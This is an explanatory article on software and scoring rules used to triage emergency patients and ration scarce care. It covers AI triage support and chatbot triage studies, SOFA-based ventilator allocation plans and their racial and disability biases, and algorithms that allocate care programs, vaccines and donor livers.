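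In *NEJM AI*, Andrew Taylor and colleagues published the largest test of triage software in daily use. Their tool advised nurses, who still assigned the triage level. iatroX, a medical website, gives the main figures. The researchers compared 83,404 visits to three emergency departments before the tool arrived with 91,244 visits afterwards. Among patients who turned out to need critical care, the share whom nurses had placed in level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so under-triage of these patients fell by about a fifth. Cheng (2026) notes in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* that patients also moved through the departments faster.

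That would be a worthwhile gain, and it comes from real patients and nurses. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from other changes, such as in staffing or the mix of illnesses. Nurses could also raise the 78.8% by rating more people as urgent. The improvement means most if the share of less ill patients placed in levels 1 and 2 did not rise too. The faster flow suggests that the departments were not overwhelmed.

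The tool was probably TriageGO. Taylor co-wrote *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of that system. Three of the paper's other authors work for Danaher, a medical technology company. A test by people with no connection to the product would be valuable.

Software can also estimate at triage who will need a hospital bed. In a 2025 comparison that epocrates summarizes, nurses correctly predicted 64.8% of admissions and a machine-learning model predicted 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

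### Missed illness against false escalation

Ashour and El-Banna (October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four of them tested how well AI-assisted triage predicted critical care or deterioration in adults, and their pooled AUROC was 0.87. In studies that compared the software directly with conventional triage, the software's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.12 higher.

The review projected that this might mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more patients wrongly escalated. Pairing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other gives three or four unnecessary escalations for each additional critical illness caught. The worst combination, 120 escalations for 12 illnesses, gives ten.

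On those numbers, the trade is worth making if missing a critical illness does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary escalation. It surely does when the department has free beds, but in a crowded department, escalated patients take beds that others are waiting for, some of whom may also be seriously ill. A hospital might therefore want a stricter threshold for escalation on its most crowded nights, although tired staff are also most likely to need the software's help then.

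The projection is only as reliable as its assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set the threshold. No one has observed these results in a hospital. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a better AUROC does not show that decisions improve at any particular threshold. They also found that few studies reported calibration or tested the software at outside hospitals.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

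Some triage now happens before the patient reaches a hospital. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users. Some users ask it whether they need to go to the emergency department.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in a *Nature Medicine* study. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the method. The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios covering 21 specialties, and three doctors used medical guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. They presented each scenario in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, a lack of insurance or a friend who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but it recommended less urgent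 care than needed in 52% of emergencies. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

The 52% figure is based on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in the released data that it represents 33 errors in 64 answers. The answers cover 16 versions of each of four scenarios, the only ones for which an emergency visit was the sole acceptable answer. Two scenarios described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), in each case with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than sixteen different patients would be.

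The test format also differed from a normal conversation. The chatbot could not ask questions. It had to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), based only on the message it received.

### What the replication found

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the general models behind popular chatbots. Their two studies support different conclusions.

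In the first, they wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in the exam format, where they had to choose a letter, and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages freely. In the asthma scenario, the forced choice caused three of the five models to fail. GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three correctly did so every time. Both Claude models were right in either format.

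The second study used the original 60 scenarios and six models, with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-5.2. On the four emergency scenarios, the results reversed:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Exam format | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

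This time, free text looked far worse than a forced choice, but much of the difference came from the scoring. Two other language models read each free answer and converted it to a letter. For the ketoacidosis scenario without test results, the models typically advised patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scorers rated this advice C, which meant care within 24 to 48 hours. Every free answer counted as under-triage was a C.

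The format affected the results in both studies, but not in a consistent direction. The replication undermines 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it does not establish that they are safe. One doctor reviewed a sample of only 23 answers and rated 20 as safe. Conditional advice also depends on the patient reading all of it, and someone who is short of breath and frightened may stop at "get seen today". Researchers could test this with conversations in which the patient answers the chatbot's questions, which neither team did.

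The asthma scenario without test results remained a problem in every format of the second study. Even in the original exam format, the models sent that patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts. The reviewing doctor did not agree that the emergency department was the only right answer, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Another finding from the original study is harder to explain by format. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at risk of suicide an alert directing them to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described a specific plan for self-harm. The replication did not test the alerts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so both studies' results may be out of date.

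### Stigmatizing details in the record

A hospital could also give a language model the triage notes and ask it which patient should go first. Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this with real records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). In each pair of patients they compared, both looked equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. When the notes were neutral, the models picked that patient much more often than chance.

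The researchers then added a single detail to the notes of the patient who would deteriorate and asked the models again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the models away from the right choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%. In every case, a stigmatizing phrase did more damage than a neutral phrase for the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

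The experiment always gave the detail to the patient who would deteriorate, so any loss of priority counted as an error. If the other patient had been labeled a frequent visitor, the same prejudice would have looked like an improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't measure a model's overall accuracy on ordinary records, where either patient might have the label, but it does isolate the harm to a labeled patient who is really in danger. The wording result is the most troubling, because describing the same fact in different words should not change a patient's place in the queue.

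Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts. That is encouraging, especially as the study judged the models by what happened to real patients, whereas an earlier study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 found racial and gender bias in GPT-4's answers to invented cases. But the newer study's results varied a lot between models, so a hospital can't assume that the model it buys is unbiased.

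Race can also affect the ranking without appearing in the notes. Zhang ran a small study with an older model, gpt-4o-mini, and varied 32 details that should not affect a patient's urgency. About three-quarters of them changed the model's judgment of urgency. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of more serious illness, and in the hospital's records White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive that way. A model without access to a patient's race could therefore still rank White patients higher, and an experiment that only adds or removes the word "Black" would not detect this.

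Jarrett and colleagues recommend that hospitals test any triage model on their own past patients before it influences care, and check whether psychiatric history or stigmatizing language changes which patients it prioritizes. Hospitals already know which of those patients deteriorated, so they can run the model on the same notes with and without these details and count how many of the patients who deteriorated lose priority when the details are included.

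## Scoring patients for scarce ventilators in a crisis

If hospitals have too few ventilators, they may have to rank the patients who need them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, only 26 American states gave guidance on how hospitals should choose, and the guidance varied widely, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020).

Most plans rank patients by SOFA score, which rates the lungs, circulation, brain, liver, kidneys and blood clotting from 0 to 4 each, for a worst possible total of 24. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, the score's designers wanted to track organ failure, whereas other severity scores are mainly meant to predict death.

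Hospitals have hardly ever rationed ventilators this way. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, mention one case in the city in spring 2020. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers apply a plan to the records of patients who received intensive care and see whom it would have turned away.

### One plan from declaration to appeal

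The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) covers the university's hospitals. A regional authority that can see demand across the area should declare the crisis. If no such authority exists, a hospital administrator can declare it, but a bedside doctor can't. Staff start preparing for triage when the hospital is running 80 to 90% above normal capacity, so that patients' scores are ready if the hospital has to ration.

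Everyone who needs intensive care is then ranked together, whatever their illness. One way to qualify is to have an oxygen saturation below 90% despite breathing at least 15 liters of oxygen a minute through a mask. (A pulse oximeter that reads too high could make a patient look too well to qualify.)

A triage team gives each patient an allocation score, and patients with fewer points get higher priority. A SOFA score below 6 adds 1 point, 6 to 9 adds 2, 10 to 12 adds 3 and anything above 12 adds 4. A major chronic illness, such as kidney failure that needs dialysis, adds 2 points. A condition that the working group expects to cause death within about a year adds 4.

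Patients with 1 to 3 points are in the red category and get ventilators first. Orange patients (4 to 6 points) are next, followed by yellow patients (7 or 8 points). Patients with a sudden catastrophic condition, such as burns with an expected death rate of at least 90%, go into the blue category and get a ventilator only if any are left.

The team subtracts 4 points for patients who are at least 24 weeks pregnant. Critical workers, including clinical health care staff and firefighters, are exempt from triage for 72 hours, and the team subtracts 4 points when they enter it. Subtracting 4 points can move a patient from yellow to red. The argument for favoring critical workers is that they can help others once they recover, but a health worker who needs a ventilator may not be back at work before the crisis ends.

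The triage officer, a senior doctor with experience of critical illness, assigns the priorities and allocates the ventilators. Members of the triage team may not treat the patients they rank, so each patient's own doctor is free to act for that patient. The working group encourages hospitals to build software that collects the parts of the score, but the officer makes the decision.

Patients in the same category have equal priority, because a difference of one SOFA point does little to predict who will survive. If there aren't enough ventilators for everyone in a category, a random draw decides who gets one, according to *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight ways to allocate ventilators. The Maryland and Pennsylvania plans break ties by age group first.

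The team reassesses patients every 72 hours, or more often if new patients arrive quickly. At the first reassessment, a patient drops to yellow if worsening organ failure has added 3 points to the allocation score, which requires SOFA to rise from below 6 to above 12. From the second reassessment on, 2 added points are enough. A patient who develops a catastrophic condition moves to blue immediately.

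Patients in a lower category keep their ventilator unless someone with higher priority needs one and none is free. A separate review committee has to recalculate the score before the officer can reassign the ventilator. The committee also checks every decision about a patient who can't speak for themselves and has no one to speak for them.

The committee reviews other decisions only if the patient's doctor or another licensed staff member appeals. It should answer within about 30 minutes, and it considers only whether the team followed the plan and calculated the score correctly. This limit keeps appeals quick, and reopening the whole plan for every patient would be unworkable. But it also means that an appeal can't help a patient whom the scoring rule itself treats unfairly.

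### How chronic kidney disease lowers priority

SOFA scores kidney function mainly by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. In a previously healthy person, a sudden rise to a high level is a sign that the new illness is damaging the kidneys, but someone with chronic kidney disease may have had that level for years.

Three hypothetical patients have equally severe pneumonia. The first has healthy kidneys, the second has stable kidney disease with a creatinine of 4 milligrams per deciliter, and the third is on dialysis with a creatinine of 7.

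| | Healthy kidneys | Stable kidney disease | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liver and clotting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **SOFA score** | **5** | **8** | **9** |
| California points for SOFA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| California points for chronic illness | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| California category | Red (1) | Red (2) | Orange (4) |
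| New York priority, by SOFA alone | Highest | Intermediate | Intermediate |

Under New York's guidelines, the second patient loses the highest priority because of a problem that the pneumonia didn't cause. California's wider categories avoid this, but the patient on dialysis gets points twice for the same kidney problem. Either set of points alone would have left the dialysis patient in the red category.

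Kidney failure can reduce the chance of surviving a critical illness, which is some reason to count it in a plan that aims to save the most lives. Counting it twice, or treating a stable creatinine level like a sudden rise, is not justified. Staff could instead score the change from the patient's usual creatinine level, if the records show that level.

### Equal scores with unequal risks

Black Americans have more kidney disease than White Americans, and their creatinine levels are higher on average even when their kidneys work equally well. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) tested whether SOFA therefore overstates Black patients' risk of death. They used records of 95,549 Black and White intensive care patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

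Black and White patients both had a median score of 4, but Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. A Pennsylvania plan gives top priority to patients with scores below 6. In that group, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of White patients'. Black patients' odds of death were 9% lower than White patients' at equal kidney scores, but 9% higher at equal clotting scores.

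The Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and diagnosis reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The study can't show what caused the rest, but Miller and colleagues argue that a fair triage rule matters more here than an explanation.

They also estimated how many Black patients the plans would wrongly turn away. They had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by 2 points to make the odds of death equal among Black and White patients who qualified for care. With that change, another 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of all Black patients' stays, would qualify for care in a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania plan.

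That figure may be too high, because making the average risk equal among everyone who qualifies is different from making it equal at the cut-off. A Black patient with a score of 7 may still be at higher risk than a White patient with a score of 5, even if SOFA exaggerates the difference. The bias looks real, but it is less certain how many people it would harm.

Other studies differ on which groups fare worse. In a 2021 article, Harald Schmidt and colleagues reported that SOFA-only triage gave ventilators to 44% of Black patients and 54% of White patients, figures that Mills quotes in *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*. The Black patients had arrived with higher scores, averaging 9.2 compared with 7.5 for White patients.

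In *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients*, Molina, Cash and colleagues (2021) tested three sets of rules on 211 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital on its busiest day of the first COVID-19 wave. The rules were New York's, the original Massachusetts plan and a revised Massachusetts plan that counted far fewer chronic illnesses. With only 50 beds, Hispanic patients had higher odds of getting one under all three sets of rules, but not under first come, first served. With 100 beds, they had higher odds only under the revised Massachusetts plan, which about doubled their odds.

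The Hispanic patients in Boston had the fewest chronic illnesses, which probably explains much of this. Only 23 of the 211 patients were Black, too few to say much about them. The study also didn't examine whether the rules picked the patients most likely to survive.

The same plan can therefore favor a group in one hospital and harm it in another, depending on who comes in and how ill they are. Before a crisis, a hospital could test its plan on past patients' records and check both survival and who would get a ventilator. If two groups get ventilators at the same rate but one has a better chance of surviving at each score, the plan is still biased.

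### How well SOFA identifies who will die

Race aside, SOFA is a weak basis for refusing someone a ventilator. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied two prominent guidelines to 40,439 pre-pandemic intensive care admissions. One was New York's, and the other, by Douglas White and Bernard Lo, gave more weight to chronic illness.

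New York's guidelines put 8.9% of the admissions in the lowest category, and White and Lo's put 4.3% in theirs. Only 1.6% were in the lowest category under both, so most patients who would be refused first under one set of guidelines were not in the lowest category under the other. Among patients given ventilators, 39% of those in New York's lowest category survived to leave the hospital, as did 56% of those in White and Lo's. Refusing ventilators to everyone in White and Lo's lowest category would have freed only 5% of ventilator hours.

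Small choices about data, such as which readings to use, also change patients' scores. When Wunsch and colleagues used the worst readings from the first day instead of the first readings, 60% of SOFA scores changed, and nearly a fifth changed by 2 points or more. Plans and hospitals therefore need to specify which readings to use.

Missing tests are more dangerous when software calculates the score. A missing result usually counts as normal and adds no points. In Walsh and colleagues' New York City records, 30.7% of the patients who got top priority at intubation lacked at least three of the six parts of the score. Only 20% of these patients survived, about the same as in the lowest category. A program should show the triage officer which parts are missing, because a patient who scores 4 on complete tests may be much healthier than one who scores 4 on only three results.

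Researchers published a revised score, SOFA-2, in 2025. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* reports that it has new thresholds and accounts for newer treatments, with changes especially in the lung, circulation and kidney parts. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that it ranks patients only slightly better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.77.

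It is unclear whether any crisis plan has adopted SOFA-2. The plans in Walsh and colleagues' 2026 comparison date from 2021 or earlier and use cut-offs for the original score. A hospital couldn't simply apply those cut-offs to SOFA-2 scores, because SOFA-2 gives 11% of patients a higher total than the original and others a lower one. Some patients near a cut-off would change category even though their condition hadn't changed. Someone would also have to test whether equal SOFA-2 scores mean equal risk for Black and White patients.

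### Taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another

Most simulations cover only the first decision about whether to give a patient a ventilator. Walsh and colleagues also simulated the reassessments that New York's guidelines call for after two days, after five days and every two days from then on. They used records from a New York City hospital system in spring 2020 and assumed that rationing would begin when patients were using 95% of its pre-pandemic ventilators. The simulated crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients.

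In this simulation, an average of 164 of the patients lost or never got a ventilator. In 154 of these cases (94%), the triage team took the ventilator away after treatment had started. Debate over crisis plans often concerns a different decision, which is who gets the last free ventilator.

The guidelines often led to poor choices. Among patients who lost or were refused a ventilator, 44.4% had survived in reality, when they kept it, compared with 34.8% of those who received a reallocated one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The team took ventilators from 154 patients, about 71 of whom had survived, and gave them to 154 others, about 53 of whom had survived. Leaving the ventilators where they were would have saved very roughly 18 more lives.

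The main problem was how the guidelines treated patients who recovered slowly. Nearly half of the patients chosen for rationing had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a SOFA score of 8 to 11 or a lower score that wasn't improving. In reality, 60.6% of them survived. New York's guidelines were written for an influenza pandemic and may have been based on faster improvement than many people with COVID-19 showed.

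Walsh and colleagues then changed the order within the lowest category so that patients with the highest current SOFA scores lost their ventilators first. More patients (188) lost or were refused a ventilator, but the share of them who would have survived fell to 25.3%. This is promising, but the researchers tested the change on the same patients they had used to find the flaw, so it might work less well in another outbreak.

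When rationing starts can matter as much as how patients are scored. The simulated crisis began when 250 patients were on ventilators. According to figures in Walsh and colleagues' 2026 paper, the hospital system later found enough machines for a peak of about 350, and every patient in the study got one. A plan that started rationing at 250 would have taken ventilators from people while the hospital system could still find more. Under California's later trigger, the system might not have rationed at all.

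### Five rules for choosing who comes first

Most plans favor the patients who are most likely to survive, because a ventilator used on a patient who dies anyway might have saved someone else. The strongest objection is that poverty and poor medical care lower people's chances of survival, so the rule can further harm people who are already disadvantaged.

It also doesn't always save the most lives. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 60% without, and another has a 50% chance with one and no chance without. Giving the ventilator to the first patient saves 0.9 lives on average, and giving it to the second saves 1.1 (0.5 plus the first patient's 0.6). The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group accepts that what counts is the difference treatment makes. SOFA doesn't measure that difference, so the plan relies on its entry criteria to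 exclude people who could manage without intensive care.

A second approach counts the years that patients would live if they recovered. If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same chance of recovery, the 20-year-old would lose far more years by dying. Some people instead favor the young because they have not yet had the chance to live through the later stages of life. But counting years gives less weight to people with disabilities or illnesses that shorten life, and to groups whose lives are shorter because of past injustice. The California plan rejects this approach.

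A lottery gives everyone the same chance and needs no medical records, so biased data can't affect it. It also gives ventilators to some patients who will almost certainly die while others who would have recovered go without. But if a score barely predicts survival, replacing it with a lottery causes few extra deaths.

Hospitals normally treat critically ill patients in the order they arrive. This is simple, and doctors don't have to remove a ventilator from a patient who might recover on it. The New York City simulation makes that advantage look larger. The objection is that people with poor transport, little access to care or good reason to distrust hospitals tend to arrive later. Being first is also a matter of luck, and the California working group argues that equality requires hospitals to consider reallocation.

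Finally, a plan can give priority to people from disadvantaged areas. A version of the Pennsylvania plan raises their priority by subtracting a point from their score. Miller and colleagues describe a hospital reserving some ventilators for people from disadvantaged zip codes and ranking patients separately within each group. They point out that even an unbiased score doesn't account for some communities having more people who need intensive care. But a zip code is a crude measure, because it would favor rich residents of poor areas over poor residents of rich ones. The hospital may also save fewer people if it passes over patients with a better chance of survival.

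### Whether saving lives conflicts with the other aims

Ethicists often assume that a plan for rationing ventilators has to sacrifice some lives to save more years of life or treat groups more equally. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, tested this with records of 3,707 admissions of ventilated adults in Rochester, New York. They repeatedly drew patients at random, assumed there were too few ventilators, and used each allocation rule to choose who got one. They assumed that patients who didn't get one would die.

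The table shows the results with one ventilator for every two patients. All figures are gains over a lottery, per 1,000 patients in the group:

| Rule | Lives, all patients | Life-years, all patients | Lives, Black patients | Lives, Hispanic patients | Lives, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in 10-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
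| SOFA, every point counts | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York 2015 (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA and severe illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Saving lives and saving life-years did not conflict much. Ranking patients by age did best on both, because younger patients were more likely to survive and had longer to live afterwards. Survival fell from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% among those over 85. If a future illness killed many young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, ranking by age could lead to more deaths.

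Saving lives conflicted with equality between racial groups. New York's guidelines produced the most equal results but saved fewer than half as many lives as ranking by age. White patients had the smallest gains under most rules. Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester were younger, by about 8 and 11 years on average, so any rule that considered age favored them.

Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down", because equality comes mainly from giving up large gains for some groups. Among 1,000 patients with Rochester's racial mix, switching from New York's guidelines to ranking patients by age would save about 13 more Black patients and 5 more Hispanic patients, but 7 fewer White patients. Someone who cares most about total lives should accept that tradeoff, but someone who thinks age is an unfair reason to refuse treatment need not.

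These results come from one hospital system, and the investigators suspect that poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to its competitor. The system's records showed no significant racial gap in survival after adjusting for age, unlike those in the larger study of SOFA scores. The simulation didn't allow reallocation, which caused most of the harm in New York City. The choice of rule matters less in a milder shortage. With ventilators for 90% of patients, ranking by age saved only 2.9 more lives per 1,000 than New York's guidelines.

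Counting life-years can also introduce inequality. The investigators estimated each patient's remaining years from tables for people of the same age, sex and race, so saving someone from a group with a shorter average life counts for less. A hospital that used such tables to choose patients would build that inequality into its decisions.

### Disability complaints and people who already use ventilators

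In spring 2020, disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services that several state plans put people last because of a diagnosis. Alabama withdrew a 2010 plan that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia. Pennsylvania revised its plan so that particular disabilities no longer automatically lowered a patient's priority. The office then closed both complaints.

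White and Lo updated their guideline in the same month because of concerns that it broke antidiscrimination law. The original added points for moderate dementia and for cancer with an expected survival of less than ten years, although patients with either condition can survive pneumonia. But Wunsch and colleagues found the new version hard to apply to individual patients, and noted that other guidelines based on it went back to listing specific diagnoses.

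A list of diagnoses is easy for staff or software to apply consistently, but it treats patients with very different prospects alike. Judging each patient's chance of survival avoids this problem, but it gives the triage officer more room for prejudice about what a disabled person's life is like. Requiring the officer to record a medical reason for each judgment would at least give a review committee something to check.

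In 2022, the civil rights office issued further guidance, and several states changed their plans in response. Walsh and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the chronic-illness rules they simulated may still be open to legal challenge, especially those not based on an individual estimate of whether the patient will survive to leave the hospital.

Disability can still worsen a patient's SOFA score after diagnoses are removed from the list. SOFA rates brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving on request. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak can score 11 out of 15, which adds 2 SOFA points. As with stable kidney disease, staff could correct for this by comparing each patient with their own normal condition.

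People who use a ventilator every day have worried that a hospital could take their machine and give it to someone else. They might put off going to the hospital until it is too late. After a complaint, Tennessee added a rule in June 2020 that hospitals should not reallocate these personal ventilators. The California plan also protects these ventilators, and it leaves people on ventilators in long-term care out of triage unless they come to an acute care hospital.

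That protects the machine, but not the person's priority for an intensive care ventilator if they become sicker. In the California plan, severe chronic lung disease that requires a ventilator at home can add 4 points, which moves a patient with a SOFA score of 5 from the red priority group to orange. The plan lists this among conditions that people typically survive for a year or less, although some people live on home ventilators for many years. It is also unclear whether the rule covers someone with healthy lungs but weak breathing muscles.

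## Algorithms that share out beds, organs, vaccines and follow-up care

Hospitals have rarely used SOFA scores to ration ventilators, but software helps share out other scarce care every day. The software scores each person on a measure such as expected health costs or expected survival. A rule then ranks people using these scores, and the hospital works down the list until the supply runs out.

Because the supply is fixed, anyone who moves up the list pushes someone else down. An error that raises every score by a tenth doesn't change the order, but an error that affects one group more than another changes who gets care, even if the scores are accurate on average.

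| System | What it scores or predicts | How the result affects care | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management score | A patient's future health costs | The top 3% qualify automatically | Places in a support program |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | Points for age, job and department | Highest score first | The first 5,000 doses |
| Britain's liver score | Days of life gained over five years | Highest score gets the first offer | One donated liver |
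| nH Predict | Days of care needed after a hospital stay | Disputed in court | Care the insurer will pay for |
| London bed forecast | Emergency admissions in the next few hours | Staff decide | Hospital beds |

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software suggests who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

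Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software predicted cost, and did so about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software treated low spending as a sign of good health, even when patients had low costs because they couldn't get to a doctor.

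A simple fairness check would have missed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the score might seem to favor them. The researchers simulated a correction, swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off to 46.5%. News reports often wrongly describe these figures as the share of Black patients who get help.

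Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new scores on the hospital's records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when they trained the software to predict total cost, and 26.7% when they trained it to predict the number of active chronic illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment on past data, so it doesn't show whether the new score would make patients healthier. Counting chronic illnesses is also imperfect, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

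### Stanford's vaccine formula

Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes how Stanford Medicine allocated its first COVID-19 vaccines among staff in December 2020. Stanford had more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Many were treating COVID-19 patients and placing breathing tubes, which brings a doctor close to the patient's airway. Some senior doctors who had been supervising them by video call were ahead of them on the vaccine list.

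The formula involved no machine learning, as BigDATAwire (2020) points out. It added up points under rules that people had written, for a score between 0 and 3.48 according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. Two of the inputs kept residents low:

- **Location.** Jobs and departments earned points for how common COVID-19 was among their staff. Residents rotate between departments and had no assigned location, so they got zero points for it, according to an email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).
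- **Age.** Older staff got more points. Government Technology describes a graphic of the formula with points for people aged 65 and older and for those aged 25 and younger. Most residents are between those ages.

Here is a simplified version with invented weights. Staff get their age divided by 100, plus up to 2 points for COVID-19 in their department. A 60-year-old doctor who works mostly by video gets 0.6 for age and 0.8 for the department, a total of 1.4. A 29-year-old resident on the COVID-19 ward gets 0.29 for age and nothing for the department. With the ward's 1.8 points, the resident would have had 2.09 and gone ahead of the doctor.

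Counting age made sense because older people were much more likely to die of COVID-19, but there was no similar reason to treat a missing location as zero risk. Missing SOFA results cause the opposite error by moving patients up the list.

Stanford could have caught the problem by counting how many people in each job were among the first 5,000. According to a letter from the chief residents quoted by BigDATAwire, leaders admitted the error on Tuesday, December 15, but did not change the formula before vaccinations began that Friday. Residents protested, and the chief medical officer apologized. Stanford then dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line residents. Nearly 25,000 doses were also expected by the end of the year, so the mistake probably delayed most residents' vaccinations by days or weeks. A similar error in allocating organs would be harder to correct.

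### Britain's liver score and its five-year horizon

In Britain, software determines who gets the first offer of many donated livers. Under the current rules in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), super-urgent patients and a few other groups come first. For most other adults, the software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score whenever a suitable liver becomes available, using 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The transplant center has 45 minutes to respond to an offer. If the surgeon declines the liver, the offer goes to the next patient.

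The score is a subtraction:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant counts survival only over the next five years. Take two invented patients, aged 30 and 65, who could both use the same liver. The table shows how many years each would live on average:

| Period counted | Age 30: without → with transplant | Gain | Age 65: without → with transplant | Gain |
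|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 → 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 → 4 | 3 |
| 20 years | 6 → 17 | 11 | 1 → 11 | 10 |
| Whole life | 6 → 35 | 29 | 1 → 12 | 11 |

The older patient gains six times as much as the younger one over five years, but less than half as much over a lifetime. The score counts only the first five years, so it ranks the older patient first. In this example, it would have to count almost 20 years before the younger patient ranked first.

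Offering the liver to the older patient may still be the right choice, because the 30-year-old can probably wait for another one and both might then live. This only works if the younger patient eventually reaches the front of the list, which may take years if enough patients in their sixties keep joining. A short horizon is also practical, because nobody can predict a patient's survival 30 years ahead with much confidence.

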